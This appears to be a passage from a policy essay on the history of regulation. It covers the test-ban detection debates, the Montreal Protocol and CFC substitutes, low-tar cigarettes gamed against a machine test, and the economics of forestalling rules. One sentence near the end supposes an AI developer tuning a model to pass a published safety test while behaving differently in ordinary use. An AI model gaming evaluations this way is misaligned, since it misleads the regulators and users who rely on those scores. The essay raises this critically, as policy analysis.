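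There is also good evidence for the opposite lesson, that the search for perfect detection gave opponents of a ban a respectable reason to refuse. Teller suggested the research on muffling and then argued that the Soviets could exploit such weaknesses. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected Rainier no further than 250 miles away, and revised this to about 2,300 miles after scientists protested. Nobody in Washington decided in advance how good detection had to be, so opponents could respond to each improvement by proposing a more elaborate method of cheating. More seismology also could not settle the disagreement over how dangerous an imperfectly policed ban would be. The 1958 panel that Bethe chaired thought the risks were small, while Nitze's panel thought that tests below the threshold would still let the Soviets study most of the important principles of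 weapon design.

Still, research also helped supporters of the ban. Vela's earthquake counts gave the Americans a reason to ask for fewer inspections. Bethe could hardly have kept anyone's trust if he had hidden the muffling theory from the Soviets. The greater mistake was to leave the standard undecided while the research went on. The American proposal of February 1960 avoided this by naming the smallest explosion that monitoring had to detect and proposing joint research to lower that figure later. Such a treaty would have permitted small tests for some years but stopped most of the large ones that followed.

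## Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, plastic foam and spray cans, and to clean circuit boards. Chemical companies could not yet supply replacements for several of these uses. The test-ban negotiators had waited for seismologists to improve their instruments, but the Montreal negotiators set limits first and arranged to revise them as technology improved. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), the treaty has since halted 99 per cent of world production of ozone-destroying chemicals.

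### What CFCs do and what industry said about a ban

CFCs sold well because they are cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Their stability also allows them to survive for decades in the lower air and drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) describes what happens next: ultraviolet light breaks the CFC apart and releases chlorine. In the simplest version of the reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and then loses it to another oxygen atom:

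Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is then free to start again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. DuPont was the world's largest producer, with more than half of American capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. A DuPont spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. Those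 figures measured the size of the industries, and would have been the cost of a ban only if CFCs had no substitutes in any of their uses.

### From the first warning to DuPont's withdrawal

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a consumer products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and others followed. Oregon banned CFC propellants, and the United States ended the use of CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Time reported that manufacturers switched to substances such as butane. Companies were therefore already adopting a cheap substitute before the federal rule. But European producers continued to sell CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20 per cent of the world market.

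Substitutes were harder to find for the other uses of CFCs. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending regulation beyond aerosols and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The threat of regulation soon faded, as the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to further rules and new reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. DuPont then stopped funding its research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes cost more and could not compete while customers were free to buy CFCs.

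A lawsuit and a scientific discovery renewed the pressure to regulate CFCs. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous. Under the settlement, the agency had to decide about domestic CFC production by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring, much faster than anyone had predicted.

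World CFC production was also growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began calculating how this growth would affect the ozone layer, and found significant losses under almost every scenario. Steed and the Alliance's director expected strict American rules unless industry acted first. In September DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFC production. Industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, which greatly strengthened the case for ending CFC use.

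A year after DuPont's announcement, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont decided within a week to stop making CFCs. The company told a senator that it planned an orderly phase-out, but the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that it gave no timetable. It later committed to finishing by the turn of the century, as Glas explained on the company's behalf in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

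DuPont made this decision before it had substitutes ready to sell. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont and its nearest American rival, Allied-Signal, expected safety tests on their leading candidates to take at least five years. DuPont had recently abandoned a promising solvent for electronics because it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. According to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*, DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for new refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company launched its first range in 1991.

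### Whether the substitute or the rule came first

This order of events suggests that companies developed most of the substitutes because they expected a rule. In the early 1980s DuPont had several candidate substitutes but no reason to expect a rule, and it shelved them. In 1986 it expected a rule and returned to them. Maxwell and Briscoe report no chemical breakthrough in between, although European producers suspected that DuPont had made one and was keeping it secret.

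Maxwell and Briscoe offer a commercial explanation instead. CFCs were no longer very profitable, and the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, so competition would be weak. But customers would pay the higher prices only if governments took CFCs off the market. Some observers suggest that DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were expiring. This is unlikely, because Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, says they expired in the 1940s.

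The earlier marginal-cost example left out firms like DuPont, which gain from a stricter rule because they own the technology needed to comply. But DuPont preferred a treaty to an American law, because the law would have left foreign rivals free to keep selling CFCs. It also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

The research of the 1970s still helped. Without it, industry could hardly have promised substitutes within five years, and Maxwell and Briscoe think that known alternatives made the switch feasible. The partly developed substitutes made regulation easier to accept, and the prospect of regulation then led industry to fund the rest of their development. This conclusion rests mainly on the behaviour of one company, DuPont, and the effect of the political threat is hard to separate from that of the scientific evidence, because both weakened and strengthened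 at about the same times. DuPont's executives always said that they had followed the science. Their 1988 decision to leave the business doesn't show which motive mattered more, since by then science and profit both favoured leaving.

A technology-forcing rule sets a target that existing technology cannot meet at acceptable cost. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 was a harsher example than the Montreal Protocol. It required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and of nitrogen oxides by the same amount a year later, although no manufacturer had a device that could do this in ordinary use. The EPA refused the companies' request for more time in 1972, but a federal court made it reconsider, and in 1973 it granted a one-year delay with weaker interim limits. To meet these, manufacturers fitted most 1975 cars with catalytic converters,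 which pass exhaust gas over metals such as platinum to turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. Refiners had to supply unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst. Congress postponed the full limits again and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides, so new cars did not meet the original target for unburnt fuel until about 1980.

### Replacing CFCs use by use

The main substitutes for refrigeration came from two related families of chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, but they also contain hydrogen, which makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Regulators compare such gases by their ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a kilogram does relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, and by their global warming potential, which is the warming a kilogram causes over a century relative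 to carbon dioxide. The annexes to the Montreal Protocol give these values:

| Chemical | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

CFC-12 was the usual coolant in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and HFC-134a became its main replacement in cars. The high price of substitutes had a limited effect on customers because coolant is a small part of the product's price. Suppose a refrigerator sells for $600 and contains $1 worth of CFC-12. A coolant that costs ten times as much adds $9, or 1.5 per cent, to the price. Redesigning compressors was a more serious expense, but manufacturers could manage it if they did it when bringing out new models. Owners of existing equipment worried that they would no longer be able to buy CFCs to service it, and recycling old coolant helped to supply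 them.

Plastic foam makers use a gas to form the bubbles in the foam. Some switched to chemicals outside the CFC family, and their use of CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected. Others adopted HCFCs as a temporary substitute. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that Vietnam, for instance, has since had to eliminate newly made HCFC-141b from its foam factories.

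Electronics companies, which used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, surprised DuPont most. DuPont hoped to sell them a new solvent that would work in the same machines, but many switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make boards that did not need cleaning. Their switch removed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. One firm's environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that the industry could see the ban coming and preferred to move at its own pace. A regulator who had asked only chemical producers about replacements for CFC-113 would probably not have heard about the best option.

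### Early and later estimates of the cost

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) finds a clear pattern of companies and trade associations overestimating the cost of rules they opposed. People often cite the CFC ban as a rule that cost far less than industry had claimed, but the best test for CFCs gives a more mixed result. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared two sets of American cost estimates with costs inferred from later market prices. RAND Corporation analysts published the first set for the EPA in May 1986, and the EPA published the second in August 1988.

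| Date of estimate | Chemical | How the estimate compared with later prices |
|---|---|---|
| May 1986 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Much too high |
| May 1986 | CFC-113 | Slightly too low |
| August 1988 | CFCs in general | Apparently too low |

The errors therefore went in both directions, even though such estimates came from independent analysts and officials as well as industry. The result for CFC-113 shows that limiting the chemical had more than a negligible cost, even though the electronics industry switched quickly. Hammitt measured marginal cost, the cost of eliminating one more kilogram, which can be high for the last users even when most have found something cheaper.

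Advance cost estimates for rules in general also tend to be too high, though the tendency is weaker. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The advance estimate of total cost was too high for 12 of them and too low for six. Often the estimate was too high because the rule reduced emissions by less than planned, as can happen when people do not fully comply, so its benefits may have been smaller too.

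Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that the ozone treaty's costs have been substantial and that the danger was much less serious than people first said. He has a point about costs, since owners of working equipment did pay for the change. His view of the danger is harder to accept, because NASA's lowest ozone reading over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone in a column of air) in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

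### How the treaty tightened its own limits

The 1987 limits were too weak to solve the problem. EPA officials had said that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. If factories release 100 units a year, this implies that natural processes remove about 15. A 50 per cent cut would then still let the total grow by 35 units a year, compared with 85 without a cut. Because the treaty gave poorer countries longer to comply, Time magazine expected a worldwide cut of only 35 per cent, which would leave growth at 50 units a year.

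The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review its limits on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years, based on expert panels' assessments of the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. The technology experts include people from companies that use the chemicals, who know whether a substitute works in a factory. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, lists several steps for the 2026 scientific assessment, including successive drafts, an outside review and a week-long meeting in Geneva to agree on the summary.

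Members can then tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment". They try to agree unanimously, and if that fails, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. An adjustment binds every member after six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. When a substitute becomes practical, the panels can report this and governments can lower the limit at their next meeting, without negotiating another treaty.

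| Year and place | New limits |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | CFCs: no increase above 1986 levels from 1989, 20% cut by 1993, 50% cut by 1998 |
| 1990, London | CFCs: phase-out by 2000, with ten more years for poorer countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | CFCs: phase-out brought forward to 1996 in richer countries; HCFCs: phase-out by 2030 |
| 2007, Montreal | HCFCs: almost complete phase-out brought forward to 2020 in richer countries and 2030 in poorer ones |
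| 2016, Kigali | HFCs: 85% cut by 2036 in richer countries, 80–85% by 2045–2047 in poorer ones |

The first panels reported in 1989, in time for the London meeting. By then DuPont had announced its withdrawal from CFCs, and Maxwell and Briscoe consider industry's position critical to the London decision, along with the stronger science. In 1991 DuPont's executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George Bush soon announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995, and the other rich countries agreed to nearly the same date in Copenhagen. The threat of regulation had produced substitutes, which then helped bring about stricter rules. But DuPont did not control this process. Congress taxed its windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted the HCFCs it planned to sell.

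Poorer countries had a different objection, which was that richer countries had consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs and a few Western companies owned the substitutes. In London the richer countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of converting factories and equipment, but they refused to make companies license their technology. Countries that could otherwise have kept expanding their production joined because of the money. It has to be renewed every three years, and for 2024–2026 the fund received a record $965 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). VietnamPlus reports that at their meeting in November 2026 the members agreed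 on $695 million, 28 per cent less than for 2024–2026.

### The substitutes warm the climate

HFCs solved the ozone problem in refrigeration, but they contribute to global warming. A kilogram of HFC-134a causes about an eighth of the warming that a kilogram of CFC-12 does, so the switch reduced warming at first. But demand for cooling keeps growing, and if use of HFC-134a rose to about eight times the old level of CFC-12 use, the climate benefit would disappear.

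Maxwell and Briscoe report that some car industry executives were already worried in the 1990s about the long-term acceptability of HFC-134a. But the treaty covered only chemicals that destroy ozone, and the EPA kept HFCs on its list of safe substitutes for years. In 2015 the agency moved some of them to its list of prohibited substances, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt in 2017, holding that the ozone law allowed the EPA to make companies replace ozone-destroying chemicals, but not to make them replace the substitutes they had already adopted.

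Governments responded internationally with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which brought HFCs into the Montreal Protocol although they do not harm ozone. This let governments use the same panels, timetables and fund instead of building a new system. In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 gave the EPA power over HFCs. The industry's main trade group had joined 35 other business and environmental organisations in asking for a phase-down, according to Courthouse News. Supporters said the law would help American companies make and sell the next generation of coolants, an argument similar to DuPont's reasoning in 1986.

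Early results are encouraging. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members have met their first targets. The secretariat administers the treaty, so it has an interest in describing a success, and its figures depend largely on what governments report. For one gas, HFC-23, atmospheric measurements imply emissions that differ from the official figures. The secretariat warns that new coolants will not be enough while demand for air conditioning grows so fast, and also recommends better equipment and buildings that need less cooling. The official scientific assessment of 2022, cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), estimates that the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100 if countries carry it out in full.

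### The state of the ozone layer

The 2022 assessment sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates assume that countries keep their current policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. In November 2026, researchers expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

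The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still contained as much ozone-destroying material as it did in 2000.

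Part of the remaining delay comes from a treaty exemption that lets chemical companies keep making ozone-destroying substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery. The exemption lowered the treaty's cost for chemical companies but also gave governments less reason to check how much was leaking.

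## Cigarette filters and the rules they delayed

The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals by weight, which factories could measure. Governments that wanted safer cigarettes relied instead on a laboratory machine that did not smoke the way people do. Manufacturers designed cigarettes that scored well in the machine's tests, and for decades health authorities advised smokers who could not quit to switch to them.

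In the 1950s, several studies found that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer. Other researchers produced cancers in mice by painting their backs with tar, the sticky residue of tobacco smoke. Manufacturers responded with filters and later with cigarettes sold as low in tar. Public health authorities endorsed these in the 1960s, reasonably assuming that people who inhaled less tar would get less cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), often called Monograph 13, reports that the average tar reading of American cigarettes fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12 in 1997, but it found no sign that changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

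### How the machine smoked

The usual cigarette filter is a plug of cellulose acetate that traps some of the tar. Many filters also have ventilation holes, rings of tiny perforations 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. When somebody draws on the cigarette, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Across 32 American brands, this air made up 0 to 83 per cent of a puff.

The official American test was named after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising. A machine drew a 35-millilitre puff over two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette burned down to a set length. The laboratory then measured the collected tar and nicotine. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen these settings arbitrarily in 1936 to compare the cigarettes of the day, which were nearly all unfiltered and similar in size. Manufacturers generally called a cigarette "light" if it yielded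 about 6 to 15 milligrams of tar in this test, and "ultra-light" if it yielded less.

A manufacturer could lower the machine's reading without reducing what a person could get from the cigarette. With faster-burning paper, the machine took fewer puffs before the cigarette burned down. A longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop sooner, but a person could still smoke the tobacco under the wrap. Ventilation holes had the largest effect, because the machine never covered them and always drew gently.

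### What smokers took in

People smoke mainly for nicotine, and an addicted smoker who gets less from each puff will adjust to make up the difference, which researchers call compensation. Because the ratio of tar to nicotine in smoke is fairly constant, a smoker who recovers the nicotine also recovers the tar.

Taking bigger puffs is the simplest way to do this. If d is the share of a puff that is air from the holes, a smoker needs a puff of

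35 / (1 − d) millilitres

to get as much undiluted smoke as a 35-millilitre puff on a cigarette without holes. For Marlboro Lights, with d at 0.23, that is about 45 millilitres, which is easy. A brand with 40 per cent air needs 58. One with 83 per cent air needs 206, which hardly anybody could manage, so its smokers have to compensate in other ways too. They can puff more often, for example. Across 32 studies, people took an average of 43 millilitres every 34 seconds. That comes to about 76 millilitres a minute, more than twice the machine's 35.

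Smokers can also cover the holes with their lips or fingers, usually without knowing the holes are there. *Why Low Tar Cigarettes Don't Work* (Jarvis and Bates, 1999) reports a test in which a British government laboratory taped over the holes and ran the cigarettes through the official machine. For comparison, the label of the best-selling British brand listed 12 milligrams of tar.

| | Silk Cut Ultra | Marlboro Lights |
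|---|---|---|
| Tar on the label | 1 mg | 6 mg |
| Measured, holes open | 1.4 mg | 6.3 mg |
| Measured, half the holes covered | 4.5 mg | 7.6 mg |
| Measured, all the holes covered | 12.3 mg | 10.5 mg |

Few smokers cover every hole. Researchers who examined stains on the filters of smoked low-tar cigarettes found signs of significant blocking on 58 per cent and extreme blocking on 19 per cent. Blocking seems to matter much less for moderately ventilated brands. In one experiment with Marlboro Lights, the carbon monoxide in smokers' breath rose by about 5 parts per million whether or not they covered the holes. Industry scientists reported smaller effects from blocking than independent scientists did, partly because they kept the smoking machine set to small, slow puffs.

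Smokers can undo much of the difference between brands by puffing harder. In 1998 the Canadian province of British Columbia made companies test their cigarettes under more realistic conditions as well as standard ones. The tar from Matinee Extra Mild rose from 4.7 milligrams in the standard test to 26 in the more realistic one, and the tar from a regular brand, du Maurier King Size, rose from 15.2 to 36.9. The mild cigarette delivered 31 per cent as much tar as the regular one in the standard test and 70 per cent as much in the more realistic test.

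Blood tests avoid the problem of choosing settings for a smoking machine. The body turns nicotine into cotinine, which stays in the blood long enough to indicate how much nicotine a person has absorbed. Surveys of ordinary smokers found little or no relationship between their cotinine levels and the nicotine yields of their brands. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who chose to switch to brands with lower nicotine yields appeared to compensate completely for the difference.

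### Whether low-tar smokers had less cancer

The evidence on disease was harder to interpret. From the late 1960s, studies in several populations found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. If the cigarettes caused the difference, lung cancer deaths should have fallen as nearly everyone switched to them. Instead, the death rate among white American men rose until 1990, and the rate among women was still rising when Monograph 13 appeared. The American Cancer Society also ran two very large studies more than twenty years apart. Smokers in the later study used cigarettes with much lower tar readings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked a day and for how many years.

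The monograph offers two explanations for the earlier, encouraging results. People who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health, so they may have been more likely to quit or cut down after the researchers had recorded them as smokers. The usual adjustment for cigarettes per day may also have hidden part of the harm. For example, a woman who smokes 20 regular cigarettes a day might switch to a light brand and go up to 25. Comparing her with people who smoke 25 regular cigarettes a day will make the light brand look safer, even though switching made her smoke more.

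These explanations are plausible, but the monograph does not prove that low-tar cigarettes had no benefit. It deliberately puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the cigarettes reduced harm, because a smoker who believes the claim may decide not to quit. It also leaves open the question of young people who had only ever smoked low-tar brands.

### What the companies knew

Lawsuits in the United States made public some 33 million pages of tobacco company documents. In 1975 a Philip Morris study found that regular Marlboro smokers took in no less smoke from Marlboro Lights. A British American Tobacco (BAT) researcher wrote in 1978 that ventilation holes offered a "marketing opportunity", since a cigarette could have a low reading on the machine but deliver more to a smoker who puffed faster. Another BAT paper discussed the British government's tables ranking brands by tar, and included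 the question "should we 'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables?"

Jarvis and Bates, who selected many of these passages, were writing for Action on Smoking and Health, a campaign group, and chose damaging ones. But Gladys Kessler, a federal judge who heard both sides, came to a similar view. In August 2006, in United States v. Philip Morris, she found the major companies liable for civil racketeering. She wrote that they had distorted the truth about light cigarettes "so as to discourage smokers from quitting" (CNN Money, 2006). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings* quotes her conclusions that the companies knew smokers used low-tar claims as an excuse not to quit, and that they publicly denied that compensation was nearly complete.

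The documents also describe technical fixes that might have worked better, such as filters that removed particular poisons and a palladium catalyst that reduced the carcinogens in smoke. No company brought one to market with proof that it reduced harm to smokers. The National Cancer Institute blames the industry's insistence that smoking had not been shown to cause disease, since a company could hardly advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that its others were dangerous.

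### Which rules the cigarettes delayed

There is less evidence about what governments would have done without low-tar cigarettes. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians called in 1962 for restrictions on advertising, higher tobacco taxes, tighter rules on sales to children and clinics to help people quit, according to the House of Commons Health Select Committee's *Minutes of Evidence*. The government banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, but from the 1970s governments relied largely on voluntary agreements with the industry. Companies put warnings on packets, and in the 1980s they agreed to lower the average tar yield of the cigarettes they sold. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that additives still came under a voluntary agreement (Hansard, *Tobacco Products*, 2002). Parliament passed a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising that year, forty years after the College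 had called for restrictions.

Factors other than the low-tar programme help explain those forty years. David Hinchliffe, who chaired the Commons health committee, was complaining about lobbying and payments to members of Parliament when he said in 2000 that the industry had "run rings around the British Government for 50 years", as ICIJ reported in *U.K. considering formal investigation into cigarette smuggling*. Those tactics would have slowed legislation whatever the cigarettes were like. Governments also liked the tax revenue, and many voters smoked. Some public health experts sincerely supported lower tar as a second-best policy. Strong rules also passed while low-tar brands were spreading. The US Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. No comparable country went without low-tar cigarettes, so nobody can say how much sooner the other rules would have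 come without them.

The effect on the rules that did pass is easier to document. The European Union set legal limits on tar, which stood at 12 milligrams by the late 1990s, and enforced them with the same kind of machine. A company could comply largely by ventilating its cigarettes to let in more air. Internal documents show that Philip Morris planned to lower the readings of its European Marlboros mainly in this way. Regular Marlboros sold in Britain were 19.5 per cent ventilated, compared with 10.2 per cent in the United States, and for Marlboro Lights the figures were 44.9 and 22.5 per cent.

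Companies' internal records contain more about customers than about legislators. They show that manufacturers tried to keep worried smokers from quitting, and Kessler found that the companies had succeeded in deceiving those smokers. It is reasonable to suspect, though still an inference, that the same cigarettes also held back taxes or advertising bans, since a government that can point to falling tar readings has less need to do anything unpopular.

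Governments eventually acted against the labels. The EU banned words such as "light" and "mild" from 30 September 2003, though *Low Tar* notes that manufacturers seemed to be using white and silver packets to suggest the same thing. In the United States, Kessler ordered the companies to stop using such words from January 2007 unless an appeal delayed the order, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. The companies appealed. The FTC withdrew its support for the machine test in 2008, and in 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which took the words off packets from June 2010, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrections, including one on the lack of any significant health benefit from light cigarettes. The advertisements finally ran in 2017 and 2018, according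 to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

The 2009 Act also began requiring manufacturers to show that a tobacco product significantly reduces harm as people actually use it before advertising it as less harmful. Light cigarettes would not have met this requirement.

### The theory of forestalling

Economists have studied when an industry profits from improving its behaviour to avoid a rule. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in a journal in 2000) models this as a three-stage game, using pollution as the example. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise and lobby for a rule, which takes time and money, and firms lobby against them. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rule results.

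Firms can forestall a rule with a voluntary clean-up somewhat weaker than the rule consumers could have won, because consumers will accept less to avoid the cost of lobbying. If organising is very expensive, consumers will stay out of politics and firms need not do anything. If it is very cheap, consumers may demand so much that firms would rather risk a political fight. Forestalling therefore occurs mostly between these extremes. It is also easier when firms can act together, because each would prefer to let its competitors pay for the clean-up.

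The paper's most surprising result is that forestalling can leave both sides better off than a political fight would have. Firms volunteer only if it is cheaper for them than the fight. Under the model's assumptions, a voluntary clean-up also strengthens the consumers' position, because if they then lobbied, they would spend less and end up with more total abatement than if firms had done nothing. If they still prefer not to lobby, they must be at least as well off as the fight would have left them.

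The supporting evidence comes from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of chemical releases that American companies have had to report since 1987. Releases of seventeen chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although the paper describes them as unregulated. States with more members of conservation groups per person had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped, as one would expect if firms feared a rule. But there were no earlier figures for comparison, and the companies reported the releases themselves.

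*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* offers more direct evidence about the public. It describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials read about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is a reason to look closely at industry-wide promises such as the White House accord on AI that six technology companies signed in September 2026. But the experiments measured what people wanted after reading about a programme, and real campaigners might be harder to discourage.

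### How much a false figure costs

The earlier marginal-cost example can show what forestalling does to an industry and the public. With c at 1, the best rule required 50 units of risk reduction and gave society a net benefit of 2,500. Suppose that campaigners can be sure of getting this rule, but only by spending 600 on a political campaign. Society's gain is then 1,900. If firms volunteer a cut of v units instead, the benefit minus the cost is 100v − v². Campaigners who care about this total have no reason to fight once

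100v − v² = 1,900, which gives v = 50 − √600, or about 25.5.

Industry pays 25.5² / 2, or about 325, instead of the 1,250 that the rule would have cost it. The more expensive the campaign, the less firms have to offer:

| Cost of the campaign | Voluntary cut that forestalls it | Cost to industry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 800 |
| 600 | 25.5 | 325 |
| 1,600 | 10 | 50 |
| 2,500 or more | 0 | 0 |

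Society is no worse off with the voluntary cut of 25.5 than with the campaign and the rule, but the public receives about 925 less, after allowing for the money it saves on the campaign, and industry keeps the difference. Campaigners who counted only the public's benefit would hold out for a cut of about 39, which would cost industry 767. The consumers in the economists' model are somewhere in between, because they care about pollution but also pay higher prices when firms clean up.

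All of this assumes the voluntary cut is real. Suppose firms spend the 325 and announce a cut of 25.5, but the true reduction is half that. The public's benefit is then about 1,194, and the net benefit is about 870 instead of 1,900. Campaigners who knew this would run their campaign and leave society about 1,030 better off, but they don't campaign because they believe the announced figure. If the true reduction is zero, which is close to what Monograph 13 concluded about light cigarettes, society loses the whole 325.

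In this example, all the harm comes from the false measurement. An honest voluntary cut leaves the total unchanged, even though it is only half as strict as the rule it replaces. The economists' optimistic result also depends on honest measurement, since consumers in their model can see exactly how much firms have cleaned up, and firms cannot go back on it. They also recommend that competition law let firms coordinate voluntary clean-ups, which seems unwise where those firms also influence the measurement. Kessler found that the tobacco companies had used their close coordination to deceive the public.

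The machine accurately measured how much tar it took from a cigarette, but treating this as the amount a person would inhale misled smokers. Once the test was fixed and public, engineers could design cigarettes to score well on it. An AI developer that trains a model to do well on a published safety test could create a similar gap between the model's score and its behaviour in ordinary use. Regulators can reduce this risk by checking results in people who use the product, as the cotinine studies did, and by changing a test when its scores don't match those results. Scientists had published evidence by 1983 that smokers of low-yield cigarettes did not absorb less nicotine, but the FTC endorsed the test for another 25 years.

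### Promised climate technologies

Even a technology that nobody has built on a useful scale may weaken the case for a rule. Many plans for limiting global warming rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air with new forests, machines or power stations that burn plants and bury the emissions. Some scientists study solar geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Critics worry that the prospect of these technologies makes governments cut emissions less now.

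Suppose a country's climate target limits it to 100 units of carbon dioxide in total. If its planners expect to remove 30 units later, they can approve 130 units of emissions and still appear to meet the target. If the technology removes only 10, the country overshoots by 20, and by then it is too late to undo the emissions. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made this objection to climate scenarios in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), calling reliance on future removal a high-stakes gamble.

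Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argue that something like this has already happened in climate policy. In *The Co-evolution of Technological Promises, Modelling, Policies and Climate Change Targets* (2020), they trace international policy since 1992 and find that each new way of setting targets came with new technological promises, including carbon capture at power stations and later carbon removal. In their view, these promises repeatedly helped governments delay emissions cuts. The history fits their claim, but as with tobacco, no one can observe what would have happened without the promises. Governments that disliked the cost of cutting emissions might have found another justification for delay.

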